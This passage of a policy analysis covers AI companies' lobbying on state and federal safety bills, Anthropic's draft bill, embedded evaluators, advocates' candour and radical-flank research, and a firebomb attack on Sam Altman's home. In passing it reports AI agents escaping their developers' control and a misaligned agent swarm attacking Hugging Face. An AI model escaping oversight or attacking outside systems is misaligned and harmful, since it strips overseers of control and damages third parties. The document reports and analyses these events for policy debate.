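Bills are also more likely to pass when industry accepts them. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews how Congress treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. Federal rules were most likely when people who wanted regulation could compromise with an industry that feared growing state requirements more than any single federal rule. Similarly, CSIS found that the state AI bills that passed were the ones closest to industry practice. The historical pattern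 also means that companies bargain largely because of state laws, so advocates who help remove those laws too early lose much of their leverage.

Companies can move quickly, too. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because AI is advancing faster than laws can pass. Anthropic had outside evaluators in its offices about a month after promising them, while California took about eight months to pass SB 53.

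### How companies influence the rules

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen without bribery, if officials hear mostly from the industry and come to see problems as the industry does.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in American AI policy and how companies try to bring them about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. The interviews show what informed observers believed was happening, which is weaker evidence than a record of laws that changed because of company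 influence.

These experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. Critics on the right tend instead to accuse AI companies of using regulation to hinder their rivals. The libertarian magazine Reason made this accusation against Amodei in 2025 when he argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The laws passed since then give the accusation little support. SB 53 places its main duties on Anthropic and its biggest competitors, not on start-ups. The more likely danger seems to be rules too weak to constrain any large developer.

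Money and jobs can tie advocates to companies without any lobbying. Amodei has donated to Public First, the political network that ARI's Brad Carson co-founded. ARI has also published a passage on preemption that is almost identical to one in the policy framework Anthropic released in June 2026. The resemblance doesn't show who borrowed from whom, and ARI's version is stricter in one respect. It would leave states with full authority until Congress had implemented a strong law, while Anthropic's would require only that such a law exist.

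People also move from policy work to AI companies. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI testing institute. Dean Ball, who in 2025 proposed trading away state laws, is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Anyone hoping for such a job has a reason not to offend the employer. Ball still speaks publicly about the risks, though, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a personal essay in which he warned that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

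Access to an AI company can also depend on not criticising it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outside groups seldom face such crude terms, but a group that needs a company's permission to test its models may soften a report without being asked, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

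### The record on earlier bills

The table sets out what the two companies did about the main bills.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favoured the result | Opposed |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Lobbied against | Had asked the White House for relief from state bills |
| SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed after legislators removed the audits | Asked California to accept European or federal commitments instead |
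| RAISE Act, 2025 | Criticised in June, welcomed in December | Welcomed in December |

Anthropic has usually supported AI bills after amendments weakened them. After Wiener cut back SB 1047 in August 2024, Amodei told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that he wasn't certain. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days after legislators dropped its audit requirement. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company had reflected on the lessons of SB 1047 and thought Washington was moving too slowly. Anthropic also noted in its endorsement that the bill "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

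Such a pattern can have innocent explanations, since amendments can fix real faults. The RAISE Act is a useful test of this. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. But the bill did not cover smaller companies, and the amended act, which Anthropic welcomed, still has the 72-hour deadline. The more important changes were probably the smaller fines and the removal of the duty to implement safeguards.

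The fight over the 2025 ban is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Albergotti reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a measure the White House wanted, and that officials working on AI policy came to see the company as an obstacle. Anthropic has also broken with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks.

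OpenAI has changed its position more. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that same week, and that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft that week too. This is the kind of agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' experts described, though OpenAI did it publicly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had by then also helped to fund Leading the Future.

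### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers its own draft of a federal AI safety bill. Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to have safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each company and its models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours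 to tell the department.

Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. States would lose their rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

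In June, Anthropic (2026) had published the Advanced AI Framework on which the draft was supposedly based. The two differ in several ways.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for overriding state laws | A federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | None beyond the bill itself |
| Evaluators | Possible licensing, official ratings and random assignment | Registration, with no licence |
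| Who could stop a model | An agency or a court, as options | A court only |
| Grounds for stopping it | Missing or poor evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Escapes that developers must report | Those causing death or injury, or involving deception that raises catastrophic risk | Also those in which a model gains access to outside systems |

The framework itself suggested relying on a court. But under the framework, an imminent catastrophe was a reason to act faster, such as through a provisional order that would lapse if a court did not uphold it. The draft instead allowed an order only if a catastrophe was imminent.

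### How advocates received it

Zvi summed up the draft as the FRONTIER Act with stronger preemption, stronger transparency and weaker enforcement. He objected most to the timing, because Anthropic was offering to give up state laws in the last months of a Republican Congress. He thought it wasn't obvious that the bill would make people safer than doing nothing.

Encode's Nathan Calvin went further and thought passing it would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. On his reading, states could no longer enforce laws or court orders suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government would have that power, and it would find the power hard to use. Officials would have to explain why nothing milder would work, and the judge would not have to defer to their findings. The judge would also be required to consider the harm to the developer, but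 not the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin's worry was practical because eight states were then suing OpenAI and asking for a court order to stop it testing advanced models further until it had adequate safeguards.

Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own standard, the preemption bill should not have overridden state law. He said it was weaker than the June framework, and weaker than state law in some areas, such as internal use and reporting deadlines. He also asked how anyone could think June's proposals were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

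Charlie Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred parts of it to the FRONTIER Act, including continuing employment for auditors and better access to information, though he thought the access clause had constitutional problems. He also suggested that weak enforcement could have a respectable motive, because a president who disliked a company could easily abuse broad rulemaking and shutdown powers. But he thought new bills should go beyond the FRONTIER Act because politics had moved towards safety since July. He later criticised the lack of government licensing for auditors.

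Anthropic had reasons to fear such abuse. The Pentagon had banned its products in February, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls kept two of the company's models offline from 12 June until 1 July. These events explain the court orders better than they explain the unlicensed auditors.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to critics of the draft bill. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his response and disputes much of it. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into bill form for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it that way, and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted. He added that some members of Congress will not pass a safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere. He promised to make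 clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

Two of Cimino's defences are weak. He pointed out that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, but that law uses it to define the risks companies must plan for, while the draft bill uses it to decide when a judge may stop a model. He also said the bill would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that reportedly bars every other federal agency from suspending a model.

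He had a better answer to the charge that Anthropic had learned nothing from the summer. The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which Zvi called a big improvement on earlier rules. It would also require a report when a model escaped containment and gained access to outside systems. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have had to be reported, but it would not have justified a court order.

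The argument that Congress demands preemption does not explain why the safety rules had to be so weak. The FRONTIER Act gave officials more power and already had Republican sponsors. Because Anthropic has the best reputation for safety among AI companies, its weaker bill could have pushed the negotiations toward weaker rules. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act could have argued that the act went further than even Anthropic wanted.

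### Calls to slow down

Cimino conceded that the draft contained nothing on slowing AI development, which Amodei had called for five weeks earlier. He said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

Others in the industry had asked for a slower pace before Amodei did. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

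*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for acting now: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. Amodei feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought an extra year or two would be valuable.

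He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies and democratic governments agree on common standards and limits on the pace of AI, and that these governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. Hassabis had his own plan for a standards body, which he thought would probably need industry money to attract good staff. That funding could make the body both expert and easy for the industry to capture.

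Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected new laws, saying "the market forces are already there". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies risk large liabilities if their models cause harm and that customers will prefer models they can trust. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that Meta voluntarily delayed its Muse products over safety and security concerns. These incentives are real, but OpenAI had them too when it lost control of its agents. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than everything it owns.

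Others doubted Amodei's motives. Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Each company can slow itself down, as Sacks says, but it cannot slow its rivals. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow competitors to agree to slow down. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which will give them more investors who want fast growth.

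Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it, companies would have to assess risks before training or internally using advanced models, and the government could block models that independent testing found unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei now opposes broad preemption, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

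This position came six weeks after the October draft, with an election in between. It is much stronger than the draft but still only an outline. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that already exists. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* explains that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently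 within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with the same access as employees could notice a safety test that a company skipped, or an escape that it would rather not report. They might also help advocates by giving legislators a source of facts other than the companies' lobbyists. But redactions can remove the most important information, as they did in METR's November report on Anthropic.

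Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who work for the government and have legal powers, the evaluators are there by agreement and cannot order the company to do anything. Even bank examiners can be captured by the banks they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that staff were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. Evaluators who share an office with engineers they like and admire may also need reminding whom they work for, and a law could help by giving them a public employer or a guaranteed right to publish.

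### Telling a reliable ally from a convenient one

A company's support means most when the company sacrifices something to give it. By this measure, Anthropic's fight against the 2025 ban on state laws means a lot, and its endorsement of SB 53 means little. Its recent voluntary steps fall somewhere in between. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to improve later ones, but the shortest wait Amodei suggests for a law is more than four times as long.

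A company's private requests to legislators should match its public statements. The October draft did not, and the public found out only because somebody leaked it. Advocates who work with a company can ask to see the text it gives to legislators, and treat a refusal as informative. They can also watch how the company responds to criticism. Cimino promised changes within days, and Amodei later went further than Cimino had. This suggests that pressure on Anthropic works, though the Democratic victory may have influenced the company more than its critics did.

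It also matters whether a company will accept rules it cannot later drop. Anthropic could withdraw its invitation to METR for the same reason it dropped its promise to pause. A company that wants its restraint to last should therefore want a law that binds it and everyone else and is enforced by officials it did not choose.

No frontier developer is a reliable ally in seeking a halt to AI development. Amodei considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His theory that a careful company can draw others into a "race to the top" works best if that company leads the field. Zvi objects that such a company also draws others into a race to superintelligence. PauseAI and MIRI don't need an alliance with the companies to quote their warnings to legislators.

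California's legislature will soon test AI companies' support for regulation more than an essay can. The November recommendations to Newsom overlap heavily with what Amodei now says he wants. If the legislature takes them up in January, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide whether to support them as written or only after they are weakened.

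## Credibility, candour and the effect of radical groups on moderate ones

AI safety advocates will also have to decide what to say if California's legislature takes up those recommendations. Many advocates want far more than any current bill would do, and they disagree about whether admitting this makes legislators more or less likely to listen. They usually call this a question of credibility, though the word covers several things.

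### Three kinds of credibility

Officials may believe an advocate's warnings about the risk. They may trust the advocate to support a bill once its sponsors make the promised changes. They may also see the advocate as independent of any company, party or donor.

The same act can make an advocate more credible in one way and less credible or influential in another. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made Coxon's warnings more believable and showed independence from the company, but it ended any influence Coxon had there. Encode has worked on a series of California bills, which gives sponsors reason to trust it in negotiations. But a legislator who sees Encode endorse a law about published safety plans might conclude that Encode doesn't expect a catastrophe soon. METR's researchers can speak about Anthropic with more authority because they have worked there, but they had to accept the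 company's redactions.

### The case for saying what you fear

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gives up some standing as a negotiator for a better chance of convincing people. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. It fears that ordinary bargaining would weaken any law into a compromise that doesn't work, and it thinks politicians will pass strong enough rules only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

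Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable at a given time, but MIRI declined. It argued that many groups already took the pragmatic approach, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that a watered-down warning would never motivate a measure as drastic as a halt. It accepted that some people would take it less seriously or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while.

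In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's Nate Soares (2025) argues that timid warnings can do harm. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing other guests would say was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could begin within three years.

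Soares had advised friends drafting SB 1047 to be explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them thought a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares drew the opposite lesson. Ted Cruz had said that regulation would set the United States back against China, and J.D. Vance that it would protect established companies from new rivals. Neither seemed to have heard that anyone's life was in danger. Soares thinks this was partly because the request was so modest. People who expected everyone to die would hardly ask companies for annual reports, and listeners notice the mismatch. His description understates what SB 1047 would have required, which was much more than reports.

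Soares concedes that both friends took the veto as evidence for what they already believed. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents it would have won over. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a bill about extinction to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So following his advice might have prevented a California law, in return for a benefit that is hard to measure.

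*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, made the harsher accusation that people were lying if they thought a saner world would stop AI development but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies because a halt seemed infeasible. Leahy and Alfour had met many such people, and called this lying because it predictably led others to believe something false. They also said it hurt anyone who spoke openly. People kept telling Leahy and Alfour that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, and the scaling policies' supporters presented a moratorium as one extreme and their own proposal as the pragmatic middle.

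Some evidence suggests that officials will listen to blunt warnings about AI. Soares and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement, although Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, reports that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction and that 112 had backed its campaign for binding rules, although experts had warned the group that politicians would not be receptive to that message.

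A critic who replied to Alfour counted only 35 of those supporters among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The critic looked up what five of them had said about AI and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. The campaign is good evidence that an advocate can talk about extinction without being turned away, but much weaker evidence that the lawmakers who signed would vote for a costly law.

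### Asking for less while saying more

One reply to Leahy and Alfour drew an analogy with the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, an advocate who wants a halt can honestly ask for a transparency law, as long as they are open about wanting a halt.

Other replies disputed the accusers' view of what the accused believed. According to one, many supporters of scaling policies thought that a regulator enforcing them could bring the risk below 10%, so they were not hiding a wish for a halt. Another writer wanted people to be frank about the danger but not to endorse a general pause, which the writer considered bad policy. This writer argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that warming was real, but that pressure on them to endorse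 an end to economic growth had hurt it.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Soares says that an advocate can be courageous and still tell a senator that they can work together where their interests overlap. MIRI's own strategy includes the smaller request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch" so that they could halt dangerous development later. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask people who work at AI companies to say publicly that a saner world would agree not to build such systems. A commenter there who seems to work at an AI company did so, calling a global moratorium of a few decades a substantial improvement on the present course.

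Suppose an advocate who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and who wants development to stop, testifies for a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The advocate can truthfully tell the committee that under the bill the state will learn about accidents it now hears of late or never, but it would be dishonest to say that the bill will keep people safe. If the advocate mentions only the benefit of learning about accidents, the committee may decide that accidents are the worst thing the advocate expects.

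In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour counts that omission as a lie, because he uses the word for anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. Few people use it so broadly, and he grants that one can lie in this sense by accident. The witness can still apply his definition by asking what the committee will believe about the danger after the testimony.

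The witness would also pass that check by saying that AI may well kill everyone, that this bill would not prevent it, and that the bill deserves a vote because it would give the state earlier warning. A witness whose organisation is divided on extinction can present the first claim as a personal view.

Policymakers may ask about extreme risks even when advocates don't raise them. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, what risk human-like AI posed and how soon it might matter. According to one commenter's paraphrase in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Matheny said he didn't know, then recommended outside tests, audits and tracking of large amounts of computing power. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, while another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. A witness can be honestly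 unsure how likely extinction is and still call it a serious possibility, which would support the same recommendations.

Candid testimony at a hearing carries risks. Opponents can quote the witness as proof that the bill is the first step towards a ban, and a sponsor who has promised colleagues something modest may invite someone else next time. These risks are greater for groups that negotiate the bill's text than for groups that don't. They may be smaller than lobbyists fear, since in the carbon tax experiment, support for the green nudge did not fall when people were told how little it would do.

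Some people who work on policy in Washington also worry about newcomers "poisoning the well". In one commenter's example, a group of amateurs proposes a licensing law, congressional staff dismiss them as fools, and a more experienced group with the same idea meets resistance six months later. The commenter believes the problem is real, but the amateurs in the example fail because they don't understand Congress or what can pass there. A witness who has studied both can avoid those mistakes and still talk about extinction.

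Soares's advice that the bill itself should name the threat is harder to defend. Unlike testimony, which gives one witness's views, a bill has to be acceptable to everyone who votes for it, including legislators who support it because they worry about cyberattacks or fraud.

Frankness has also become more common. In September 2026 Axios quoted an insider who believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align superintelligence. An advocate who says the same thing to a committee now risks less than one would have in 2023.

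### Alarms that come early or turn out wrong

The blunter a warning is, the more credibility an advocate loses if it seems wrong. But even accurate warnings will often seem wrong. If an advocate correctly estimates a 20% chance of disaster by 2028, there is an 80% chance that no disaster happens and the advocate looks mistaken. After three independent warnings of this kind, there is about an even chance that none has come true. A warning will also look false if it persuades a government to prevent the disaster.

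Some alarms are mistaken. A commenter on MIRI's strategy pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, had dismissed the neural networks that today's AI is built on, and had played down the importance of computing power. His mistakes about how people would build powerful AI don't show that he is wrong about what it will do. But his case for near-certain extinction depends heavily on theory, so it is fair to ask how accurate his theories have been.

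A warning can also be correct but early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. If he is right, the people who called for one may have lost some goodwill. But people who had warned about loss of control for years were presumably easier to believe after OpenAI's agents escaped.

Advocates lose less credibility over a wrong forecast if they stated a probability and said in advance what evidence would change it, but they still lose some. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts and revises them openly, yet an opponent can still quote every date it has abandoned.

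Advocates also lose trust when they raise alarms that aren't their real concern. ControlAI suspects others of hiding their motives, and it now faces the same suspicion. Before it concentrated on superintelligence, it campaigned against deepfakes. One critic of Alfour's essay called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. He has also written that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including this one, partly to get its funding going.

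### Charges of seeking power and of self-defeat

Some critics accept that advocates are sincere but think their methods give people good reason to distrust them. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He means that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants, recruits students and tries to keep some research and model weights secret.

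All advocacy involves seeking some power, but Ngo thinks AI safety does this more than most causes because its members feel great urgency and focus on elites. Outsiders can't check motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. He attributes part of the backlash against AI safety to this, including journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy and the rise of a movement for open-source AI.

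The charge affects which laws are easiest to defend. A duty to publish test results gives information to everyone. A licensing board staffed by experts from the movement would look like a grab for power even if those experts were the best available. Compulsory audits might look like one too, since some likely auditors began in the same community. Ngo recommends informing the public, guarding against concentrated power and caring more about whether officials are competent than whether they are already worried about AI. He also thinks that people who feel personally responsible for making everything go well will end up trying to control others.

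A later commenter on Ngo's essay thinks it is largely out of date, because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics now becomes polarised, however its advocates behave. That is too gloomy for 2026, when the FRONTIER Act and the new House caucus both drew members from each party. Good conduct by advocates probably won't prevent a partisan split for ever, but they can easily avoid an obvious appearance of self-interest.

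Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the movement defeats itself, because spreading the idea that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful inspired people to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI months after a conference on AI safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading figures, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might speed up AI, and both agreed that it might.

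This history is the strongest part of the essay. It shows that people worried about AI helped start the leading companies, though others might have started them a few years later, once neural networks began to work well.

Landau-Taylor expected governments to make the same mistake. He argued that officials who became convinced that AI was supremely important would develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. He has been partly right, since congressional leaders from both parties worry about losing to China and no country has stopped development. But the same alarm has produced state laws, export controls on an American model and a bipartisan bill with a shutdown power. By 2026 officials could see for themselves what AI could do, so they learn less about its power from an advocate's warning than they would have in 2013, and more about its danger.

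Two of his other arguments have weakened. He saw no solid basis for expecting superintelligence soon, but AI's progress since January 2025 has provided a good deal of evidence for it. He also saw no reason to think a delay would lead to better decisions, since American institutions were getting worse. But Amodei's case for giving alignment researchers an extra year or two doesn't depend on institutions.

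### What radical groups do to moderate ones

Ngo's advice would favour the movement's quieter groups, but those groups can't control how its louder ones behave. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. Support can rise if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or fall if the public judges them guilty by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In each experiment, participants read about one campaign group, then about a moderate one whose description was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw animal blood over meat trucks. In the climate change experiment, it either marched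 or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

In both experiments, support for the moderate group was slightly higher when the other group used radical tactics, by about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random who had read about the radical tactics and one who had not, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

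The experiments also varied the first group's demands. Demanding an end to all human use of animals reduced support for that group even more than its tactics did, but hardly changed support for the moderates. MIRI and PauseAI also make radical demands, but use peaceful methods. If the result carries over to AI, their call for a halt neither hurts the public image of groups such as Encode nor makes them look more reasonable. Legislators might react differently, since they compare proposals more than protests.

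In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protest and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest, highlights the main result in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), a rise in support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth from 50.4% to 53.7%.

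The protest probably caused only part of that rise. There was no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time. Better evidence for an effect is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, a summary by the researchers who commissioned the survey, reports that each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if the link is causal, the protest explains only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, their support fell slightly, though this could be chance.

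A much larger experiment found that extreme protests did not raise support for a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey of 8,001 French people, some of whom read about a march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, for joining the movement and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the action, the bigger the drop.

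The results of smaller studies fall in between. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes an experiment in which 485 British participants read a fake news story about a campaign at a fictional university. The presence of radicals made the moderates more popular, but in a follow-up the only effect was to make the radicals less popular. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but not for the wider cause. Studies this small could easily miss an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

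Together, these studies suggest that radical tactics make the radicals unpopular, help moderate groups a little or not at all, and leave support for the policy unchanged or lower. For an advocate who wants a law, support for the policy matters most. Real coverage may also be harsher than the descriptions in the experiments. Testori (2026) notes in *Do Words Matter* that earlier work used neutral descriptions, whereas the press and social media often judge the activists.

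All these studies concern climate or animal campaigns. Social Change Lab thinks a positive effect is most likely in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Few voters could tell PauseAI from ARI, so guilt by association may be a bigger danger in AI than in those campaigns.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

That danger became real before dawn on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail* reports that nobody was hurt, and that about an hour later police detained a 20-year-old man who was allegedly threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were looking for a woman who might have helped him. He appeared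 in court on 8 July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and new details about his mental health emerged, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The suspect had published essays about AI causing human extinction, and in one of them he admired a warrior willing to kill for ideas. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) first described him as a likely follower of PauseAI. He had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

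PauseAI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home within two days. It said how many messages the suspect had posted, said he had no other involvement with the group, and stressed that it used only peaceful methods. It also made the awkward disclosure that a moderator had begun deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, then stopped after realising that investigators might need them. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes Stop AI, another protest group, condemning all violence while repeating its hope that the industry would stop.

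Sam Altman mentioned an "incendiary article" about himself and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. In Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*, he called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but also said that fear of AI is justified.

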